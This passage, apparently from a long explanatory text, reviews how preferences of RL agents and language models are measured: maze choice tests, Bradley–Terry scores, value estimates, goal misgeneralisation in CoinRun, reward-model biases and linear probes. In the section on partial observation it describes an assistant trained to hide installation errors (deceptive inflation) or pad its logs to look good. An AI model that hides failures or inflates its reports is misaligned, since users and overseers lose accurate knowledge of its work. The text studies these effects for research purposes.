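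Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test with pure colours and a 5-by-5 maze in which both shapes stayed visible. They removed dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. The smaller maze cut the time to train an agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, which made it practical to train hundreds of agents. They trained 100 agents on the yellow line, varying only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 levels.

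They measured competence by the average length of an episode. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and one moving at random took about 96. Without this measure, an agent that splits its choices evenly because it has no preference looks the same as one that is lost. The average can mislead, because an agent that solves most levels in 4 steps and gets stuck in the others may average 200, so the median is worth reporting as well.

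Most of the 100 agents still chose the gem over the red line, although several competent ones had no preference. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others kept choosing the gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this, since to a human eye green is no closer to yellow than red is.

Their explanation is based on how computers encode colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on the green grid will notice a green line, because it looks the same there as a yellow one, while an agent that relies on the red grid will miss it and go to the gem. The reward favours neither grid, so which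 one the agent learns to rely on is arbitrary.

By this reasoning, the red line should have attracted as many agents as the green one, but it had not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textured backgrounds were responsible, whose colours are unevenly distributed among the three grids. They trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. When offered a red line and a green line together, these agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice between the two lines also accounted for 56 per cent of the variation across agents in the choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

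Another experiment fits the colour-grid account badly. The two experimenters trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line shows up only in the red grid, where a yellow line looks exactly the same, so the agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. About half of them chose the gem, and the experimenters do not know why. The account is still the best available explanation of the original puzzle, but it does not fully explain what these agents look for.

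#### What changes with the seed

Agents with the same training and similar competence thus had opposite preferences because of a random number. Testing one agent, even on many levels, cannot establish what a training method produces. The 1,000 levels are used to estimate each agent's preference, and the 100 agents are used to estimate how preferences vary between agents, so more of one does not make up for too few of the other.

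To look for rare cases, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which shows up in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only agent 439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but it readily pursued purple lines. A tester who trained only 100 agents would have an 82 per cent chance of missing an oddity that occurs in one agent in 500.

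Searching so many agents also turns up apparent oddities that are due to chance. Agent 6406 appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its choices were within five percentage points of an even split, and the experimenters attributed the cycle to chance. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since if all 512 agents were indifferent between the objects in all 11 pairs, roughly ten of the 5,632 results would still be at least five points from even.

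### Correcting for accidents

The 20 per cent rate of accidental contact with the invisible object, which put the mark of a full preference at 80 per cent, also allows a correction for weaker preferences. Suppose an agent heads for the gem in a fraction p of levels and for the line in the rest, and accidentally touches the other object first 20 per cent of the time. Its observed rate r of reaching the gem first is then

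r = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), so p = (r − 0.2) / 0.6

An observed rate of 65 per cent therefore means that the agent headed for the gem in 75 per cent of levels. A rate above the 80 per cent baseline can indicate that the agent avoided the other object rather than ignored it, a difference that a count of wins alone does not reveal. Some agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80 per cent of the time, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have taken the other line for a wall and steered around it.

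Without a good baseline, an indifferent agent can appear to want an object. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent trains with a coin at the right-hand end of every level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) moved the coin to random places and found that a trained agent collected it in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A program moving randomly to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent, so the agent's rate alone is not evidence of a moderate liking for coins. The sampling error on the agent's figure is under half a point, so the difference is probably real. They attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits, which lets it survive long enough to run into more coins. The agent's behaviour supported this reading, since in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues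 were promoting their company's training method, but this check does not depend on that method.

Langosco and colleagues had used a different baseline for the same game, how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. By that standard, their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have. Invisible objects make the better baseline in principle because the agent can still get around as well as before and only loses sight of the object, while a random program also lacks the skill to get around.

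### From counts to scores

Counts for many pairs are hard to read, so testers usually summarise them with one score per object. In the logistic model, the probability that an agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, and it underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Equal scores give 50 per cent. Each additional point of difference multiplies the odds of choosing A by e, or about 2.72. Suppose A scores 1.0 more than B, and B scores 0.5 more than C:

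| Pair | Score gap | Odds | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| B over C | 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| A over C | 1.5 | 4.48 to 1 | 82% |

The last row is a prediction. A tester can fit the scores without pairing A with C, then run that pair and see whether the agent chooses A about 82 per cent of the time. This is a stricter test than transitivity. If the agent chose A over C only 55 per cent of the time, its majority choices would still be transitive, but no set of scores could match all three rates.

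#### How much 100 episodes can show

The standard error of a choice rate p measured over n episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 episodes, it is 5 percentage points for a rate of 50 per cent, so an indifferent agent's measured rate will usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent. If an agent were indifferent between the objects in each of 276 pairs, about ten of the measured rates would fall outside that range by chance. In the example, the 95 per cent intervals would run from about 64 to 82 per cent for A over B, and from 52 to 72 per cent for B over C. Given these errors, the predicted rate of 82 per cent for A over C could be anywhere from roughly 71 to 89 per cent, so an observed rate of 75 per cent would not be evidence against the model. Running 400 episodes per pair would halve the standard error. Fitting many pairs together would also reduce the error somewhat, because each object appears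 in many comparisons.

If the agent often reaches neither object, the test yields far fewer choices than episodes. When 80 of 100 episodes run out of time, only 20 choices remain, and the standard error at an even split rises to 11 percentage points.

#### When the scores mislead

Accidental contact distorts the scores as well as the counts. With a 20 per cent accident rate, no object can win more than 80 per cent of the time, however much the agent prefers it. Suppose the agent always heads for A over B, and for B over C. The preferred object wins each comparison 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. The model then predicts odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or 94 per cent, but the tester will observe only 80 per cent. The scores rank the objects correctly but space them wrongly, and the tester may attribute the inconsistency to the agent when the maze caused it. Correcting the rates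 for accidents before fitting the model avoids this.

Cyclic choices cause a different problem. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73 per cent of the time, and the tester runs every pair equally often, the three objects get equal scores. If the tester skips the third pair, the fit puts A two points above C and predicts that the agent will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, when it actually chooses C 73 per cent of the time. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that when transitivity fails, the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a practical case, matches among about 200 chess programs that the model fitted poorly. A tester should therefore run every pair, equally often if possible.

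### A ranking of 24 objects

Jason Brown and Edward Young ran the largest test of this kind in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using the robot and the 8-by-8 maze described earlier. The 12 training goals were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps, then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the red and black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, and 108 agents in all. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour grid, so results for blue should mirror those for red.

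For the tests they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent on each pair for 100 episodes and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 moves. They treated "neither" as another option and fixed its score at zero, so a negative score means the agent reached the object less often than it ran out of moves. Most objects had negative scores on average. Agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more of them.

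To test whether scores could summarise the choices, Brown and Young divided the pairs into four groups and predicted each group using scores fitted to the other three. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, with a standard error of 0.18 points, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This average covers nearly 300 agents, including others they trained later in the project, and excludes pairs where the split was closer than 55 to 45. The predicted rates were off by about 9 points on average, and sampling error from 100 completed episodes would account for at most 4. The scores therefore predict well which object an agent will choose more often, but are less accurate about how often it will choose it.

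The study's most important finding is that the agents' choices follow a ranking at all. This is surprising because each agent had trained with a single goal in view, and its reward gave it no reason to rank a green circle above or below a black plus.

#### Shape, colour and training order

Shape usually influenced the ranking more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem result had suggested. The size of the objects may explain the difference. Each square in this maze is 16 pixels wide, so a cross and a ring look different, but an agent can hardly favour the shape of something two pixels across. Brown and Young also cite earlier evidence that the type of image-processing network they used tends to classify by shape.

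The preference for shape over colour has exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The overall preference is therefore an average across the shapes and colours the experimenters chose, and a set with more diamonds and fewer crosses might have given a different result.

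In agents trained in two stages, preferences could outlast the training that produced them. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds afterwards, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature but left the agent with a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, for example, valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. One likely reason is that an agent that already goes to red things collects the reward from the start of the second stage and has little need to learn about crosses. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the final ranking a great deal if they shared a feature, but order had no strong effect if they didn't.

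### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young next asked whether they could predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network of 4.8 million parameters with a simulated learner that has ten weights, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object's value is the sum of contributions from its colour and shape, and doing nothing has a value of zero. With objects a and b in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching a is

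e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

The simulation raises the weights step by step to increase the chance of reaching the training goal. A second term in its objective rewards some randomness, which stops the goal's value from growing once it reaches 1/τ. The fitted estimate of τ is 0.698, so training ends when the goal's value is about 1.4. The second stage starts with the final weights from the first.

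A simplified version with equal learning speeds shows how this reproduces the effects of training order. Every weight starts at zero, and the agent first trains on a red diamond. Red and diamond share the increase equally and reach 0.7 each. The agent then trains on a red cross, which already has a value of 0.7 from red. Red and cross share the missing 0.7 equally, so red ends at 1.05 and cross at 0.35. An agent trained only on the red cross would have 0.7 for each. Reversing the training order leaves cross at 0.7 and diamond at 0.35. If the first goal is a blue diamond, it shares no features with the red cross, so blue and diamond stay at 0.7 while the agent trains on the red cross.

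The difference would show up in a choice between a blue cross and a red ring. For the agent trained only on the red cross, both objects have a value of 0.7, so it should choose each equally often. For the agent trained on the red diamond first, the blue cross has a value of 0.35 and the red ring 1.05, so it should choose the ring in 67 per cent of the episodes in which it reaches either object.

In the full model, agents can learn about some features faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. These effects require a table of 55 numbers. With τ and a common starting weight, the model has 57 fitted constants for all the agents. For this part of the work, the two researchers trained another 190 agents with a second, unrewarded object in their training mazes, bringing the total to 298.

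They scored the predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed probabilities match. The model scored 0.1513, against 0.3679 for giving all three outcomes equal probability. Fitting a separate score to every object for every agent gave 0.0921, but this takes 7,152 numbers and uses the same choices it is meant to predict. The model therefore achieved a little under four-fifths of the largest improvement over equal probabilities that any set of scores could give. Its accuracy was 87.71 per cent on all three outcomes and 79.03 per cent on the choice between the two objects alone. The lower figure better measures how well it predicts preferences, because the higher one also depends on predicting how often agents reach either object. Across agents and objects, its predicted values had an R² of 0.676 with the fitted scores.

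Comparisons with simpler versions of the model show which parts of the training history matter. A version that left out the first stage did much worse, scoring 0.2041. One that included both goals but not their order scored 0.1534, almost as good as the full model. The order effects are therefore real, but they account for little of the variation among agents. More impressively, constants fitted only to one-stage agents predicted the choices of two-stage agents with a score of 0.1851, about half that of the equal-probability guess.

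Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which is the study's weakest point. They reply that the many related training histories serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. That is fair for broad patterns, such as the persistence of early goals, because these appear across dozens of agents. It is less convincing for any particular agent. A new seed easily reversed preferences in the yellow-line experiments, so a second agent trained on the same red diamond might rank some objects quite differently. They also used only one kind of network, one training algorithm and one maze.

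### What puts an object at the top

A good fit on held-out pairs shows that an agent has a stable ranking of stimuli as its network processes them. This is often enough to predict what the agent will do in similar mazes. The fit is weaker evidence that the agent wants the highest-ranked object as the tester describes it.

Black objects may have ranked low because the maze walls were also black. An agent that cannot easily distinguish an object from its background will seldom head for it, even if it would choose that object when it could see it clearly. The recognition test described for the recoloured fruit would help check this, as would a second set of mazes with grey walls. If the black objects rise in the ranking when the walls are grey, their low position had more to do with contrast than with preference. The agents would first need some training with grey walls, because an unfamiliar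 background can also make them less competent.

Similarity to the training goal is harder to separate from preference. In the latent policy gradient model, similarity determines an object's value. An agent trained on a red cross may go to a blue cross because it treats the blue cross as a different object that is also worth reaching, or because it fails to register the difference, and its choices are the same either way. The agent's value estimates may not settle which explanation is right, because in CoinRun the network that chose the actions and the network that estimated value favoured different targets.

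Distance also affects the choice, and sometimes it should. Suppose an agent values one object at 1.0 and another at 0.8 and loses 0.1 for each step. It should choose the better object unless that object is more than two steps farther away. Although this preference is perfectly firm, over many random mazes the agent will choose the better object between 50 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on how far apart the maze generator tends to put the objects. Random placement keeps distance from favouring one object, but the score gap still reflects distance as well as how much the agent prefers the winner.

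Some effects of distance are less reasonable. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had trained with cheese always near the top-right corner. They gave it about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between that corner and cheese placed elsewhere. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance to it, predicted the choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing cheese. The straight-line distance made a difference even after they controlled for the number of steps.

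The number of steps to the cheese is part of the option, because a longer walk delays the reward. If the straight-line distance changes but the walk stays the same length, the option is the same, so the influence of that distance looks like a framing effect in the strict sense. The network may fail to recognise that the walks are equally long because it uses nearness in the picture as a rough estimate of their length, or it may be pulled more strongly towards cheese that appears close. Mini and colleagues favour the second explanation and say that visual closeness activates the goal, but their data do not exclude the first. In either case, a figure such as 71.4 per cent depends on the particular set of mazes as well as the network, and a tester who placed the cheese closer would have reported a stronger preference for it.

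An agent may also reach something first because it learned to do things in that order. In the game Heist, an agent must collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, to open the locks between it and a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, reports that in a maze with no locks, where the agent could walk straight to the gem, it went to the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time. The result comes mostly from one saved version of one network, but Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in their variant of the game, where agents trained with few keys and many chests kept collecting keys they had no use for. By the rule of first contact, the blue key would count as clearly preferred to the gem. A tester could learn more by moving the blue key farther away, a few steps at a time, and recording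 how long a detour the agent will make for it.

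## Reading value estimates and reward scores directly

Choice tests are slow. Ranking 24 objects took 27,600 episodes for each agent. If the agent contains a network that outputs a number for whatever it observes, a tester could instead show the network pictures of a world with fruit and a world without, then compare the numbers. This method needs no correction for accidents, and it works for worlds that would be hard to build. But the network predicts something narrower than what the tester wants to know.

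### What a value estimate predicts

The value estimate for an observation o approximates

V(o) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | o, π]

where r₁ is the reward one step from now, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over everything that might happen if the agent sees o and continues with its policy π. The rewards are the designer's, and they count only if the agent goes on to collect them with the policy it has now.

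Suppose a designer gives an agent 10 points for eating a melon and 1 point for eating a berry. Each room contains one item, the reward arrives after three steps, and the episode then ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729.

| Room | What the agent does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Melon behind glass | Cannot reach it | 0 |
| Melon on the left | Turns right by habit, and reaches the melon 1 time in 20 | 0.05 × 0.729 × 10 = 0.36 |
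| Berry in the open | Walks straight to it | 0.729 × 1 = 0.73 |

A tester who treated these scores as preferences would conclude that the agent prefers berries to melons. The melon behind glass gets the same score as an empty room, however good the melon is. If further training stops the agent from turning right, the second room's score rises from 0.36 to 7.29, although the room and the reward are unchanged.

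A tester can check whether the estimates are accurate by starting the agent from the same observations many times and adding up the discounted reward it collects. But even a perfect forecast of the designer's reward can be a bad guide to what the agent pursues. The maze agent that went for the yellow gem got no reward for doing so. An accurate value estimate for a maze with only a gem in it would be zero or less, and the agent would walk to the gem anyway. The forecast differs from the agent's preference when the agent has learned the wrong goal, and the tester is often trying to find out whether it has.

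### The coin, the wall and the way right

The best-known demonstration is an experiment on CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the agent earned 10 points for getting the coin, which was always against the end wall, and nothing else earned points. The agent was trained with an actor–critic algorithm, in which one part of the agent, the actor, is the policy and another, the critic, produces the value estimate.

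Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually stood. The agent kept going past that point, and walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

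So the designer rewarded the coin, the critic gave its highest values to the wall, and the policy moved right. These can differ because the critic is used only during training. The training algorithm compares the result of each action with the critic's prediction and makes the action more likely if the result was better. In a simple version, the comparison is r + γV(next) − V(now). Suppose the critic outputs 9 beside the wall and 5 beyond it. With γ = 0.99 and no reward, walking through the wall gives 0 + 4.95 − 9 = −4.05, so more training would have made that action less likely. But a finished agent picks its actions with the policy alone, so a low value estimate doesn't change what it does.

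Training also didn't penalize either part for relying on its shortcut. The policy had to learn which way to move, and moving right always worked. The critic had to learn when the ten-point reward was close, and the wall reliably indicated that. Langosco and colleagues describe the wall as the critic's proxy goal, but that seems too strong, because a forecast that was right in training and is now wrong doesn't amount to a second set of preferences.

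#### Why staged scenes are weak evidence

To separate the coin's effect on the critic's output from the wall's, the experimenters had to show the critic scenes that never appeared in training, such as the end of a level without a coin. Any test that separates two things that always occurred together in training needs such out-of-distribution scenes. The critic's output on them depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, because no reward ever corrected it there.

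Choice tests have this problem too, but there it is often visible, because an agent that no longer understands its surroundings gets stuck or wanders. A value estimate gives no comparable warning, since the network outputs a number for meaningless pictures as well as familiar ones. The tester could make the estimates more trustworthy by adding some of the staged scenes to the training levels, but that may change the agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the resulting agents were much better at pursuing it.

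Value estimates are more useful for comparing familiar scenes that differ in one respect, such as a room with the lights on or off. If the agent has often collected fruit in both conditions and the estimates differ, either the agent performs differently in the dark or the critic is wrong. The tester can run the episodes to see which.

### One question, every possible answer

Developers usually train language models at least partly with a reward model. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, a network learns to give the preferred reply a higher score, and developers train the language model to write replies that score well. Because the reward model scores the text it is given, the melon behind glass is no longer a problem. But the score predicts what human judges would prefer, and the language model may learn something else from it, just as the CoinRun policy learned something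 other than pursuing the coin.

The scores also have no natural zero. Most reward models use the logistic formula from the choice tests, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same set of replies had an average score of about −30 in one model and +17 in another. Because the two replies in each training pair answer the same prompt, the zero may also shift from prompt to prompt. A reply that scores 3 under one wording of a question and 2 under another therefore does not by itself show a framing effect. A safer test compares how the model ranks or spaces several replies under each wording.

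Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes text, such as words, pieces of words, emoji and fragments of computer code. Some models had about 128,000 of them and others 256,000. Of two models from the same developer, one put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and the other put "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery" there. Both put words for some minority groups near the bottom, probably because those words appeared so often in replies that human judges had rejected.

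The researchers then asked about the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. To measure sensitivity, they took a standard list that rates words' emotional tone from −5 to 5 and calculated how steeply the score changed with the rating, separately for positive and negative words. They also checked whether common words scored higher than rare ones. The table shows how many of the ten models had each effect.

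| Question | Steeper slope | Common words score higher | The same, allowing for tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing | Positive words: 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Best thing | Positive words: 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Worst thing | Negative words: 5 | 7 | 8 |

When the question was about the greatest or best thing, most models separated good words from wonderful ones more sharply than bad words from dreadful ones. When it was about the worst thing, negative words scored higher, and on average the models became more sensitive to differences among them. Only half of the models showed this reversal individually, so a given reward model may not show it.

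Christian and colleagues compare the result to an experiment in which people consider two holidays, one with many attractions and many drawbacks and one that is unremarkable. People tend to pick the first both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. This violates procedure invariance, because cancelling one of two holidays amounts to choosing the other. The comparison with reward models is looser because "love" is a good answer to the "best" question and a poor answer to the "worst" question, so its score should change. Many tokens scored badly on both, but a sensible judge would also give a scrap of code low scores on both, since it answers neither question. "Greatest" and "best" come closer to being two presentations of one question, and token scores under those two wordings correlated highly in all ten models.

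The bonus for common words is more worrying for anyone measuring preferences, because a reward model may score the rarer of two synonyms lower, which is a framing effect in the strict sense. Part of the bonus exists because positive words are more common in English. Controlling for tone removed it in most models for "best", but eight of the ten still showed it for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from the language models on which developers build reward models, since language models learn from the start to predict common words.

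One-word replies are unusual for a network trained on whole conversations, so the warning about staged scenes applies here too. The researchers found similar biases in longer replies, but those replies are also unusual because they were generated by a search for extreme scores.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Presentation also affects a reward model through its training data, because the model learned from the judges' ratings of what someone showed them.

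In 2024, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when judges see only part of an agent's work. In their example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer. If the installation fails, the assistant can let the error message appear or send it somewhere the user will never look. The judge forms a belief about what happened and rates the work by its expected worth:

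G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here s is what the agent did, o is the part the judge saw, B(s′ | o) is the probability the judge gives to each possible history s′, and G is what that history is worth to the judge. The formula is the same as the earlier one for an agent's evaluation, except that a human takes the agent's place. A reward model trained on enough such ratings learns G_obs instead of G.

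Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer is worth 0. A judge who sees no message thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, so the judge rates a blank screen 0.2 × (−5) = −1. The judge rates a failed installation −5 if the error is visible but −1 if it is hidden, so training rewards the assistant for hiding the error. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

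An assistant that left the computer alone also gets −1, although the true value of its work is 0. If it prints a long log to prove that nothing happened, using up half a point's worth of the user's time, its rating rises to −0.5 while the true value of its work falls to −0.5. This is overjustification, which means lowering the true value of the work to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues prove that if each history always produces the same observations, and the policy that looks best to the judge isn't the best one, then that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the judge doesn't know the agent's policy. If the judge knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the ratings would be right on average, but no real judge is in that position.

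People mind failed installations a great deal, but the hidden failure scored only −1 because they didn't know the installation had failed. A tester could misread that score as showing that people hardly mind such failures. The score combines what the judge wanted with what the judge believed, and the reward model doesn't record the two separately.

Later work offers partial remedies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that the reward model is usually given a full record of what the agent did, while the human judge sees only part of it. The reward model can then learn that commands which hide errors lead to good ratings. In the simplest cases, the paper recommends showing the reward model only what the judge saw. In theory, it could then learn what people value in what they see and apply that to complete records. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the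 problem extends to any serious uncertainty in the judge, including uncertainty about the future. For example, someone who rates shopping advice before the product arrives is rating a prediction. The paper proposes showing the judge a simulated outcome first. This helps only to the extent that the simulation is realistic, and how the simulation is presented may also affect the rating.

### When the question moves the judge

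A judge who sees everything may still give different ratings when the wording changes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied people's ratings of how harmful requests to a language model were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for wording, where the same people had rated both versions. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

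Such swings matter less if they cancel out across people. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent of people moved by more than 30 points, but the averages for the two wordings were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor pair, 24 per cent moved that far, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Training a reward model on many judges would average out most of the swings in the first pair, but the model would reproduce most of the 15-point gap in the second. The researchers judged the two reactor requests to be equivalent, but one mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer could reasonably think one is worse than the other, so the gap may not be due only to wording.

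Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey to test framing, with 15 participants and two pairs of prompts. The average shift was 17.7 points, but only one pair gave a statistically significant result. They also report that about 13 per cent of participants (which would be two people) moved by 15 points or more. This is hard to reconcile with such a large average. The survey is too small to be strong evidence, so the case for framing effects in these ratings depends on the larger dataset.

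Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency skews the results. In the harm data, the less consistent half of the judges rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and leaving out the highly inconsistent judges flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Part of this could come from the scale, which stops at 100, so someone who gives nearly everything 100 will look both severe and consistent. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent judges would produce better reward models.

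Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately shifted how people judged behavior. People compared short clips of a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Two natural ways to judge a clip are to add up its points and to measure regret, meaning how many points the vehicle lost through its choices compared with the best possible play.

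The two standards can rank the same two clips differently. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In the first clip, it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, scoring −3 + 2 = −1. In the second, it drives three moves towards the goal and scores −3. The first clip scores higher, but it leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal, so the best total the vehicle can still reach is −1 − 13 + 50 = 36. The second clip leaves it 7 moves away, with a best total of −3 − 7 + 50 = 40. The first clip therefore has a regret of 4, and the second has none.

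Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the points the same and changed only how they collected the judgements. Displaying one of the two quantities next to each clip moved people's choices close to the matching standard, and so did training people to use it. Changing only the wording of the question worked in some settings but not in others. In a follow-up, people trained on one task had to apply their standard to a new task. For one of the standards, the training had no effect on the new task, possibly because people were tired.

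The study was meant to help developers get judges to follow the standard that developers have to assume when they train a reward model. It is also a warning for anyone trying to read preferences from a reward model, because two teams could show the same clips to people who want the same things and still get reward models that rank the clips in opposite orders if one team's display emphasised points and the other's emphasised regret.

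### Looking for a preference inside the model

Reward models score replies from outside the language model. A tester can also look for an evaluation within the language model itself, in the activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it reads. A linear probe turns them into a score:

û = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the text, and w and b are constants fitted so that û matches utilities from another source, such as the task choices in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. For that paper, Oscar Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe to 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to tune it, and tested it on another 1,000. On the test tasks, the correlation between the probe's scores and the utilities was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When they fitted the probe without one topic, such as mathematics, and tested it on that topic,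 the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

High correlations don't show that the probe has found an evaluation. The earlier write-up *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* explains that a model may represent only that something is a maths problem, and a probe can exploit this if the model happens to choose maths problems. Keeping the task the same while changing what the model prefers distinguishes the two cases. A probe that reads only the task description should then fail, while one that reads an evaluation should follow the change.

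Gilg and colleagues did this by instructing Gemma to play an evil character. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and read the probe's score after a reply that complied. Harmful exchanges scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones in Gemma's normal role, but 1.15 higher in the evil role. As a control, they fitted a second probe to a separate network that only encodes text. On that probe, harmful exchanges scored 3.23 lower in the normal role and 1.01 lower in the evil role. This shift was in the same direction as Gemma's and about two-fifths as large, so the wording of the instruction explains some of Gemma's shift, though probably not all of it.

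They also changed the activations to see whether the choices would change. In Gemma, they added a multiple of w to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that the model picked the first task rose from about 1 per cent when w was subtracted from that task's activations to about 99 per cent when it was added. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The CoinRun value estimate could not provide this kind of evidence, because the policy did not use it. The same method had no such effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better, so a score can predict choices very well without any sign that it helps to cause them.

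Other results make it harder to call w the model's preference. The probe also separates true statements from false ones, so it may track something broader, such as whether a text is good or correct. Several unrelated directions predicted the choices too. Leaving one set of everyday tasks out of the fitting changed the direction of w noticeably, giving it a similarity of 0.7 with the original, where 1 would mean no change. Probes barely transferred between the normal Qwen and a version retrained to be sadistic. A probe fitted to one model is therefore weak evidence about a retrained copy, for much the same reason that a critic's output is weak evidence about an unfamiliar scene.

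Claims about probes need replication. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tried to predict from a model's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 84.5 per cent accuracy for a linear probe and 95.2 per cent for a small nonlinear network. When Kirin measured both again on the same model and data, accuracy was about 61 and 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

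The first version had also concluded that the model represents preference as a comparison between two replies rather than as a property of each. A linear probe can't settle that question, because applying it to the difference between two replies gives w · (x₁ − x₂), which equals w · x₁ − w · x₂, one score minus another. The result always looks as though each reply had its own score, whatever the model does internally. Such a probe can therefore never show cyclic preferences, and a tester who suspects a cycle has to look for it in the model's choices.

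Activations can still contain information that a model's answers leave out. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) used language models to judge text and found that linear probes were more accurate than the models' written answers or the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. But accuracy here means agreement with a correct answer or a human rating, and a model can represent which of two texts people would call better without being disposed to choose it.

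In studies of framing, a probe is mainly useful for helping to locate the effect. Rewording an option can change the probe's score as well as the choice, because the activations come from the same text. If both change between two wordings, the wording has probably affected how the model evaluates the option. If only the choice changes, the effect more likely arises later, for example when the model turns its evaluation into the answer "A" or "B". This works only if the probe has passed a steering test on the same model. Otherwise, a steady score may just mean that the probe measures something the choice doesn't depend on.

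## Asking a language model to choose between described outcomes

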